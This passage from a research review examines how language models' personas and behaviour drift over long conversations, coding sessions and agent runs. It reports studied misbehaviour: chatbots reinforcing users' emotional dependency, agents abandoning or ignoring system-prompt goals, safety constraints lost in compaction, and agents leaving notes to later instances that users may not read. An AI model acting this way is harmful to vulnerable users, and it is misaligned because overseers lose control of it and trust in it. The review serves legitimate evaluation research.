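Capping requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers don't have that access for most commercial models, but they can still measure whether a model's answers change. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026 and measured how much each one reinforced parasocial attachment, in which a user treats a chatbot as a person, bonds with it emotionally and comes to depend on it.

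Claude Sonnet 4 played four users: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request, such as help with a homework topic. Depending on the condition, the user then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions and company, did all three, or did none of these (the control). Five runs of each combination gave 800 conversations of up to 12 turns.

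An LLM judge scored every response from 0 to 3 on each of seven signals. A score of 0 means the response maintains a boundary, 1 means it is neutral, and 3 means it actively reinforces the attachment. The table gives each model's mean score across all five conditions and its average change per turn when the user escalated in all three ways.

| | Overall mean | Change per turn: accepts being treated as a person | Change per turn: reinforces dependency |
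|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.139 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.259 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.393 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.403 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.801 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.817 | +0.34 | +0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.821 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.987 | +0.22 | +0.10 |

When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control condition. The two Claude models were the exceptions. The Gemini and Grok models changed most over the conversation. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by 0.34 points per turn, a rate that would take it from a neutral 1 to an actively reinforcing 3 in about six turns. Models from the same company scored similarly even when they differed in size, so Singh and colleagues suspect that post-training matters more than scale. This is a reasonable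 guess, but the study covered only two models from each of four companies.

The slopes have the same problem as the regression. The simulated user had instructions to express appreciation early in the conversation, to express a genuine connection in the middle, and later to treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in its life. A model that responded to each message in isolation would also score higher in later turns, because the messages become more intense. The flat slopes are easier to interpret, since a model that keeps its boundaries under growing pressure is consistent in a stronger sense than one that keeps them under constant pressure. But the simulated user could give up after repeated refusals, and it almost always did with Claude Haiku, so there are few late turns for judging that model.

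Better evidence for carry-over comes from a benchmark by Ibrahim and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarise. In five-turn conversations with a simulated user who applied no pressure, 9 of 14 human-like behaviours mostly appeared only after the first turn. A model that showed such behaviour in one turn was also more likely to show it in the next. This suggests that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, although the user's reactions to those answers could contribute too.

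CoMPASS is also an unusually good test of how far LLM judges can be trusted, because both the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and a second judge, GPT-5.2, scored every response. Their scores ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but differed on how large the gaps between models were. The highest model's score was 7.1 times the lowest model's when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was.

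GPT-5.2 gave 8.9% of responses a 0, meaning boundary-maintaining, compared with 52.4% for the main judge, and scored most of the others as neutral. This raised the scores in the control condition and left less room for an increase. In Singh and colleagues' 24 comparisons between one kind of escalation and the control, the judges disagreed on the significance of ten and the direction of seven. By GPT-5.2's scores, both Claude models became slightly less reinforcing under each kind of pressure. The ranking of the models is therefore far better established than the size of any one model's change, which matters most for whether the Assistant stays the same.

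### When the other speaker is also a model

Ko and Geiping recount a 2025 Anthropic finding about conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 without a human to steer them. In more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state the conversations kept ending up in.

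One proposed explanation is that each copy replies a little more warmly than the message it answers. If every reply were 10% warmer, warmth would grow 6.7-fold over 20 messages. A conversation can therefore drift a long way even if each reply depends only on the previous message and neither model's character has changed in a lasting way. The same could happen with a user who responds to warmth with more warmth.

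Ko and Geiping's own debates show how different models affect each other. Each of their models tends to end up with its own recurring manner when it debates a copy of itself, and a version without assigned sides gave the same pattern. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the embeddings of the final responses that models A and B give in debates with their own copies, and $m$ the embedding of A's final response in a debate with B. The pull on A is

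$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means A moved no closer to its partner along the line, and a value of 1 means it moved all the way to its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku strongly resists its partners' influence and that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced.

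A positive pull is weak evidence that either model influenced the other. Three unrelated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are roughly equally far apart. If $s_A$, $s_B$ and $m$ were exactly equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, which gives a pull of 0.50 and a sideways movement of 0.87 even without any influence. The reported sideways movements range from 0.73 to 0.89, which includes 0.87.

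Another measure doesn't have this problem. Paired models ended on average 23.6% closer together than their separate debates had, whereas unrelated points would give a figure near zero. This may be partly because the last two messages of one debate discuss the same point. The scored behaviour is more convincing evidence. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and models did so more when paired with it than when debating their own copies. Similarly, GPT-4o mini and some others made their partners more flattering. An Assistant's manner thus depends partly on who it is talking to, even when a language model plays the user.

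### What developers report

Developers test models in long and emotional conversations before release. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance, which checks that responses don't encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The standard applied to OpenAI's newest flagship model explicitly covers consistency of character. Under this standard, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age.

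OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the risk typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on all of them, and it also improved on emotional reliance among users under 18. The self-harm and violence tests reward a model for using the whole conversation, so a model that treated each message separately would fail them even though it would look consistent.

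OpenAI built these test sets from difficult cases, many of which earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often models fail in normal use. The scores can also exaggerate progress, because cases chosen for older models' mistakes tend to favour a newer model that makes different ones.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to newer models being better at acknowledging a user's beliefs without reinforcing them. Qwen failed to do this in the conversation about consciousness.

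Later releases did not improve steadily. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely corrected them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests of harmful requests. Instructions in the claude.ai system prompt again improved the results.

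Part of the Assistant's caution thus comes from the system prompt. Someone who uses the same model through another company's product, without those instructions, may get a less careful Assistant in the conversations where care matters most. Lu and colleagues used no system prompt in their experiments, so their results may overstate how far the persona would drift in a finished product.

The September card reports one result on retest consistency in self-reflective conversations. In repeated automated interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5.1 gave highly consistent ratings of how positive or negative its outlook was. Its answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. The interviews don't show whether its answers would stay stable with a user who spends an hour insisting that the model is conscious, which is the situation in which Qwen's projection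 fell.

### How much simulated users can show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations in which a language model plays the user. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from real ones and recommend repeating the experiment with people. In its September card, Anthropic similarly calls the result of a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

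Simulated users could exaggerate the problem. The one in CoMPASS had instructions to keep escalating when the chatbot objected and never to treat its interpretation as an insight. Many real users would change the subject or take the advice. A simulated user may also pass on its own habits, as Ko and Geiping's debates suggest. When three different models play the user, the quirks of one are unlikely to explain the result, but all three are chat models and may share some habits. The simulated customers and students that Jeong and colleagues studied were too cooperative and asked for clarification too often. A simulated user in distress with those traits would be unusually articulate and attentive.

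These results could also understate the problem. Singh and colleagues note that the documented cases of harm often involve months of daily use, while their conversations stop at 12 turns. In one trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok model went much further, calling the user its beloved and supporting a plan to live entirely for the chatbot. This is only one run, but it shows that stopping at 12 turns can miss the worst behaviour. Real users also have memories, moods and relationships that a page of backstory doesn't reproduce.

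These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured the size of either. Comparisons between models or between topics should be less affected, because both sides of each comparison used the same simulated users. The finding that therapy-like talk lowers the projection more than coding does is therefore fairly secure for the three models tested. It is still unknown how far the projection would fall with a real person, or how often harm would follow.

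Anthropic partly addresses this problem by taking real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users have shared through the feedback button, and testing whether Claude can correct course partway through one that has already gone wrong. Users who press a feedback button aren't typical of all users, but the history and the distress are real. A researcher could also use this method to settle the question that the regression leaves open, by presenting the last message of each conversation once with its real history and once without it, and comparing the two responses.

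## Long coding sessions with tools

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI let a language model read files, run commands and edit code, often for hours. Lu and colleagues found that short coding conversations kept their models close to the Assistant in activation space. *ContextEcho*, by Xianzhong Ding, Yangyang Yu and colleagues, studies behaviour after much longer sessions. It asks a model the same personal question after a real session and after meaningless text of the same length, so a reliable difference between the answers must come from the session's content.

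### Questioning copies of a session

Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions. Of these, 48 were software work, and most of the rest were research or manuscript writing. The shortest session has 28 user messages and the longest has 2,484. One user message can lead to many steps, since the model may read a dozen files and run the tests before it replies. In 42 of the sessions, the tool compacted the conversation at least once, replacing older messages with a summary to save space.

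A personal question in the middle of a session would become part of it and could influence everything that follows. Ding and colleagues therefore copy the session up to a chosen point, add one question to the copy, record the answer and throw the copy away. In a short sentence before the question, they ask the model to set the coding aside for a moment. In the control condition, they replace the session with "Lorem ipsum"-style filler that has the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.

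This control matters because length alone can change how an agent performs. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding around the task. Even models with context windows of a million tokens or more lost over half their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks.

The full set has 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and work as a coder. The main score uses only the five questions about coding. These cover the model's favourite programming language, whether it has ever debugged a frustrating problem, what kind of code it finds most beautiful, whether it gets tired of helping with bugs, and what it would redesign about itself.

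Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which condition it came from. An answer that disclaims having preferences before discussing the merits of several languages scores 3. One that names Python as the favourite and never hedges scores 0. For a point $t$ in the session, a model $M$ and a set of questions $P$, the drift gap is

$$\Delta(t, M) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\bar{J}^{\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar{J}^{\text{session}}_{t,p}\right)$$

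where $\bar{J}$ is the mean score of the answers to question $p$. The scores below are invented.

| Question | After filler | After session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite language | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Frustrating problem | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most beautiful code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tired of bugs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Redesign itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Two of the five questions produce the whole gap of 0.6. The gap also doesn't measure how high or low the scores are. A model that scored 1 on every question in both conditions would have a gap of zero, even though it hardly ever disclaimed anything.

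### One session, 23 models

Ding and colleagues put the five questions to 23 models from ten organisations at points along a single Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. All but one model answered at 12 points. The average gap was at least 0.30 in size for 17 models, and all 17 disclaimed less in their answers after the session. The count of 17 depends on the threshold, because three more models had gaps between 0.25 and 0.28.

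| | After filler | After session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 2.63 | 2.38 | +0.25 |
| Command A | 2.82 | 2.35 | +0.47 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Each pair in the table comes from one company, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its gap. Whether the model reasons before answering doesn't predict the gap either. Ding and colleagues call the missing effect in Opus 4.1 the most pressing open question. Part of the explanation may be that this model had little register to lose, since even after filler it scored 0.88, far below GPT-4o's 2.57 after the real session. Opus 4.1 states preferences in both conditions, but judged by the gaps alone it would look like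 one of the most stable Assistants in the panel.

With all 25 questions, the gap was smaller in 22 of the 23 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose gap rose from 0.63 to 0.72. In six models with clear drift, the identity questions produced a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.40 for experiences, 0.42 for preferences and 0.63 for the relationship with the user. Simple factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. That rules out a general breakdown after a long session but little else, because an answer like "56" can't show a personal register.

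All 23 models continued a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the assistant, so only Sonnet 4.5 was continuing its own session. GPT-5 and Command A, for example, were continuing the replies of another company's model, which has its own way of talking. They may have copied that voice, and their gaps might differ after sessions of their own.

A transcript from another model can also affect whether an agent keeps to its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated stock-trading job with instructions to maximise profit, then sent them messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. It measured drift as roughly the share of the budget in stocks that went against the instruction. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B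 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal consistently across the paper's experiments.

A model's own history can also keep it pursuing an earlier goal. When Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. So the ContextEcho gaps might not shrink if each model continued its own work.

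### How early the change appears

To test whether the change builds up over a session, Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 in all 57 sessions, at ten evenly spaced points and around every compaction. The mean gap was 0.165. The gap was present at the first point and then declined slightly, averaging 0.04 higher in the first third of a session than in the last third.

Early in the long session, with 25 answers per condition at each step, four Claude models showed three patterns. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 never showed a clear gap. The margins of error are about ±0.4, so the step at which each gap appeared is uncertain, but none of the gaps took thousands of steps to develop. Lu and colleagues' regression also showed little sign of a gradual build-up in ordinary conversations.

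Most runs couldn't show whether the gap grows with transcript length, because they gave the model a fixed window of about 30,000 characters instead of the whole transcript. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with complete transcripts and found a change from start to end of 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.18. This makes a large build-up unlikely, but an increase as big as the average gap would still fit the data.

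Compaction made no reliable difference to the gap, which changed by −0.03 on average across 169 compactions. The researchers had decided in advance that a change within ±0.08 was too small to matter, a fairly generous margin given that it is half the mean gap. The result fits with *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which reports that managing the context lets agents run for longer without substantially changing how they work.

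Instructions may be more easily lost than register during compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes work in which compaction silently erased safety constraints given to an agent at the start. A summary written to preserve task information can easily omit a rule that hasn't come up. The register can survive compaction if the latest few messages are enough to produce it.

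The history of a session hardly seems to matter. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one, the scores changed by less than 0.02. Identity answers stayed near the top of the scale in every condition, so even after hours of debugging, the model's answers still identified it as an AI. However, Claude Code sessions produced about twice the gap of Codex CLI sessions in the same model. One tool's livelier voice may explain this, but the two groups of sessions also differ in their users and tasks.

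Meaningless earlier text also has an effect. The corpus gap was 0.68 when a working session was compared with a fresh chat, but 0.20 when the reference was Lorem ipsum. Someone comparing a fresh chat with a working session in practice would notice the larger gap, but about 0.48 of it appears even with filler text, so most of it is not due to the work.

Ding and colleagues added three newer models in September 2026, after they had registered their analysis plan. They used the procedure from an earlier comparison of models on ten sessions, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, and its gap was positive in all ten sessions. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16. GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.01, and its gap was positive in only four sessions.

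Opus 4.8 had scored 0.04 in the July round of the same comparison. Within one product line, the effect of a coding session therefore went from almost nothing to the strongest on record, so a result for one version doesn't reliably predict the result for the next. The near-zero figure for GPT-6 Astra could mean that it still disclaims preferences after a session, or that it states them with or without one, as Opus 4.1 does.

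### How far to trust the scores

These figures depend heavily on the judge. When models from five families scored Sonnet 5's answers in the 57 sessions, the mean gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to +0.166 with Sonnet 4.6. The judges' scores differed on whether the sessions made Sonnet 5 more or less Assistant-like. Their combined estimate was 0.037, about 1% of the scale, and the average of just the Sonnet and GPT judges was indistinguishable from zero.

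This is close to a null result for Sonnet 5, but not for every model. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under all five judge families. The open model Qwen3-32B, scored by a judge from NVIDIA, had a gap of 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. There is good evidence that some models change their register after coding work, but it is too early to say how much the typical model changes.

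Small samples also made some results unreliable. In a first audit of 19 models with five answers per condition, both judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00. With 25 answers to each question, the gap became +0.44 and +0.54, which shows that two judges can agree perfectly on a sample that is unrepresentative. The panel's largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session with one answer per question and deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

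Ding and colleagues also used measures that don't involve a judge. One counts features of the text, such as dashes, paragraph breaks and phrases like "as an AI" and "I prefer". The main pattern in these counts agrees with the judge's scores. This shows that the judge was responding to something visible in the text, although the rubric rewards or penalises some of the phrases counted.

The other measure is a practical test in which the model must output one terminal command with no introduction or formatting, and a program checks whether it did. All four Claude models failed more often after a real session than after filler.

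| | Register gap | Fall in compliance, percentage points | Length of answers relative to filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.83 | 52.9 | 2.3× |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.72 | 20.3 | 6.8× |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.63 | 37.9 | 7.5× |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 | 7.9× |

The table gives a reason to doubt Ding and colleagues' view that persona drift causes the longer answers and broken formats. Opus 4.1 has no register gap, yet its answers grew the most, while the model with the largest gap had the smallest increase in length. A coding session seems to change several habits at once, including register.

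The effects on task performance were mixed. Performance did not drop on formats that fix every character of the output. When three models produced the next tool call in a session, the real transcript helped them choose the right arguments, mainly when the task had not changed. Ding and colleagues attribute this to useful information in the transcript. On four new tasks, they found no consistent effect on coding ability.

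They also tested whether the Assistant Axis explains the register. They steered one middle layer of Qwen3-32B towards the Assistant at several strengths. The projection recovered as intended, but the register score fell by 0.24. Lu and colleagues had found that capping a single layer did too little to change behaviour, so this is weak evidence that the axis and the register are unrelated. It does mean that a normal projection doesn't prove the register is normal. The two studies also took different measurements, as Lu and colleagues recorded models answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question.

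### A reminder that works too well

Ding and colleagues found that an exchange of about 78 tokens brings the scores back up. A user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. A second message demonstrates the desired format, a one-line command. The reminder alone raised the register score to about 3 but left compliance with the format at around 30%. The demonstration alone raised compliance but left the register score low.

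To see whether the content mattered, they replaced it in Sonnet 5 with exchanges of the same shape about other things.

| Inserted text | Mean register score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for short headings | 1.90 |
| Request for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| Instructions repeated before the session and before the question | 2.99 |

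Asking the model to convert kilometres into metres raised the score by 0.46, a third of the effect of the real reminder, even though the request has nothing to do with the model's character. Any brisk, well-defined exchange apparently moves the model partly back to its formal manner. On four strict output formats that the demonstration hadn't covered, compliance was 82.1% with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions, so the conversions worked about as well as the reminder.

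The remaining two thirds of the effect can also be explained without a theory about persona. The reminder says that the model has no preferences, the next question is about its favourite language, and under the rubric an answer of "none" gets full marks. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 2.77 after the reminder, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 and 3.00. The models were following a recent instruction, not returning to a register they had lost in the session. They followed it reliably, and Sonnet 4.5 showed no decline over 20 further exchanges.

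### A change of manner or of character

Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in register and make no claim about an underlying persona. "I don't have preferences" and "Python" look like contradictory statements about the same speaker, but the model's answers about its identity stay steady, and a unit conversion easily shifts the score. Both findings suggest a change of manner.

Some of the answers that count as drift may be the more accurate ones. In one test without the introductory sentence, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.00 on the question about a frustrating problem after Lorem ipsum filler and 0.00 after the coding session. The assistant had taken part in hours of debugging during the session, so it had a real problem to describe, which it lacked after the filler. In another printed answer, which scores 1 out of 3, the assistant recommends Python because of the work in progress. Unrelated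 coding sessions also contain bugs and a preferred language, which could be why they lower the score equally.

This explanation works less well for the questions about the user, which include whether the two are friends and whether the model thinks it is conscious. The gap on these questions was just as large in the models that drifted. If a model disclaims consciousness in a fresh chat but stops doing so after a debugging session, its stated view of itself is inconsistent, even if its name and its status as an AI never change.

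To test whether a stated preference affects a model's choices as well as its talk, a researcher could repeatedly give the model a task that any programming language would suit, either after a session in which it names Python as its favourite or after filler. If it chose Python equally often in both conditions, the stated preference would affect only how the model talks. For now, the closest evidence comes from experiments that put an agent's instructions in conflict with its values.

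### Values in long agent runs

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One version told the agent to skip a security check to save time, and the opposite version told it to always run the check. Comments in the code, ranging from a colleague's tip to a notice about auditors and fines, opposed whichever instruction the agent had.

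GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to skip the check, but by the ninth task it violated that instruction in every run. When told to run the check, it rarely skipped it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise abandoned an instruction to export personal data without anonymising it, but not the instruction to anonymise it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and stopped anonymising the data under pressure.

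GPT-5 mini drifted badly if drift means departing from the system prompt. Yet its departures show a consistent preference for security and privacy, which survived an instruction to ignore them. An agent can therefore become less obedient over a session because its values are stable. The balance between obedience and these values did shift, since the violations started at zero. Saebo and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulated context, but each new task also added comments arguing the same point, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more arguments from that of a longer session.

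Values that come only from a prompt appear to be less stable. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) assigned agents values such as openness and conservation and measured how well their programs performed. When the agents could edit their values after each round, the differences in performance shrank to a third. The agents given openness got worse and those given conservation got better. They may have drifted back to a common default, or dropped values that hurt their results.

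Differences between models can persist for much longer. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* ran simulated societies for 15 days. Each was populated by agents based on one model, except for one society that mixed models. The agents could move around, socialise and commit crimes such as arson. In one representative run, the Gemini 3 Flash agents had committed 683 crimes by the end. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that Claude's society was the safest and that the Grok agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. Emergence AI says that the numbers varied between runs but each society's overall behaviour was consistent. This is a company's account of its own product. Because the agents influence each other, the results are also better evidence of how a model behaves in a group than of any single agent's character.

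The kind of work an agent does can also affect the opinions it states. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes 3,680 sessions that he ran with Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. For half of the agents, the manager accepted the work quickly. The rest had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong with it. In a survey afterwards, the agents with the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The manager's tone and the fairness of the pay made no big difference.

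The shift was small, between 2% and 5% of the scale, but in Sonnet 4.5 it was large compared with the normal variation between answers. Imas suggests that the agents took on the persona of someone who does that kind of work in the real world. Some written answers showed that the model suspected it was in a study, and the purpose was easy to guess because the survey on inequality came straight after the unfair treatment.

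In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the agents each wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. New agents that read notes from the repetitive job expressed less faith in the system than the others did, even though their own work was easy. Starting a new session normally removes the effects of earlier ones on the Assistant, but many agents now keep notes between tasks, and the user may never read them.

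## Different tasks, question formats and stored user information

An agent that says Python is its favourite language after hours of debugging may or may not choose Python more often in its work. The same uncertainty applies to every trait that researchers measure by asking the model about it. Developers would like a quick test, such as a questionnaire, to predict how a model will behave in other tasks.

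Suppose a model describes itself as cautious and then gambles heavily in a card game. This mismatch shows an inconsistent character only if three other explanations are ruled out. The model might have described itself differently if asked again (retest noise). The wording or order of the questions might have produced the answer (format sensitivity). Or the losses in this game might be so small that a cautious person would gamble too (appropriate adaptation to the task).

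### What questionnaires measure in a model

The usual questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 short statements that the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A trait's score is the average rating of its statements. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the researcher subtracts those ratings from 6 before averaging. A model that gives 4 to both "is talkative" and "is reserved" gets 4 and 2 for extraversion, an average of 3. Without this step, a model that agreed with everything would look very extraverted.

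Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models this questionnaire and another on darker traits such as narcissism. They tried 250 orders of the statements and 100 rewordings. In the main experiments, the models always chose the most probable answer, so the differences came almost entirely from the format. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the ratings of a single statement had a standard deviation above 0.3.

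If a model rates a statement 4 in nine of ten orders and 5 in the other, its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages about nine statements, so shifts of this size can partly cancel out and leave a fairly steady profile. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but their experiment measured only questionnaire answers.

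Larger models gave steadier answers, although rewording the statements made the largest models' answers vary more. Adapting the statements to language models, for example by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", didn't reduce the variation, so the variation isn't just a result of asking a model about human experiences.

In a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, reasoning before each answer increased the variation. Word sampling was partly random, so this variation combines noise on retest with the effect of order. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its rating, and different runs can produce different justifications.

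Ratings can be very steady when the prompt stays the same. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of the six models, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean score. These models had a patient description to refer to, so the default Assistant may be less steady.

Older studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they varied different things. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) found no significant change in GPT-3.5-Turbo's Big Five scores when it repeated the test every two weeks. In *LMLPA* (2024), reversing the rating scale changed GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 16 of 44 questions, compared with 6 when the questions were open-ended. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes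 model scores as more volatile than people's and strongly affected by changes in the input. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo are long outdated, but results still depend on the instrument, as with the coding sessions, where judges disagreed, and a study on Swiss votes in different languages.

### Do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 chat models. They adapted tasks from psychology:

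- a card game in which turning over more cards can bring gains or losses
- a word-association test for social bias
- factual questions on which the model states its confidence twice
- moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

Post-training reduced the variability of Big Five questionnaire scores by 40%. But only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This alone doesn't show inconsistency, since an agreeable person can stay friendly without changing their mind about a moral dilemma.

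Broad traits don't predict specific acts well in people either, and the correlations rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked about the exact behaviour in the task. One item was about intending to flip cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item is about being a cautious person. In people, such specific intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

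The researchers tested 11 models, each under 54 conditions that differed in random seed, amount of randomness, system prompt and the policy that the questionnaire described. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, specific self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding the implicit bias test. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. They then ran the task in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

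| | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report across the two set-ups | Behaviour across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behaviour disappears when the two are measured in separate conversations. The self-reports are still fairly repeatable, but a model's behaviour after the questionnaire does not show how it behaves without one. Noise can't fully explain this, because pure noise would give a correlation near zero between the two set-ups, and in Qwen 235B it was −0.96. Answering the questions apparently changed the behaviour, so a sycophancy test given straight after the questionnaire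 partly measures the questionnaire's effect.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Honesty held up best among the tasks, but Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because they couldn't fully check whether the questionnaire's framing affected it.

On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to be fair produced more stereotyped answers, but the scoring could cause this apparent contradiction. The researchers scored behaviour relative to the policy in the questionnaire and reversed the sign for the opposite policy. Suppose a model always has a bias of 0.5, and rates the fair policy 5 and the opposite policy 1. Its behaviour then scores −0.5 under the fair policy and +0.5 under the opposite one. Self-report and behaviour correlate at −1, and behaviour correlates across conversations at +1, although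 the bias never changed. The reported correlations of −0.66 and +0.98 may mostly reflect a constant bias that the model's stated intentions don't affect.

These correlations test whether a single model's stated intentions and actions vary together, not how stable the model is. If its stated intention never changed and its actions always matched, there would be no variation to correlate, so a perfectly consistent Assistant would get no score.

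Giving the models a character to play didn't restore the lost correlations. With 30 different character descriptions, self-reports became steadier in 75% of model-task combinations, but no model's self-reports became reliably correlated with its behaviour if they weren't already. For honesty, the correlation in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Leins and colleagues noted that assigned roles can also fade in a long conversation while direct answers stay in character. In *Stable Personas* (2026), characters with strong assigned traits described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18, but observer ratings of how strongly they expressed those traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

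### Steering what a model says and what it does

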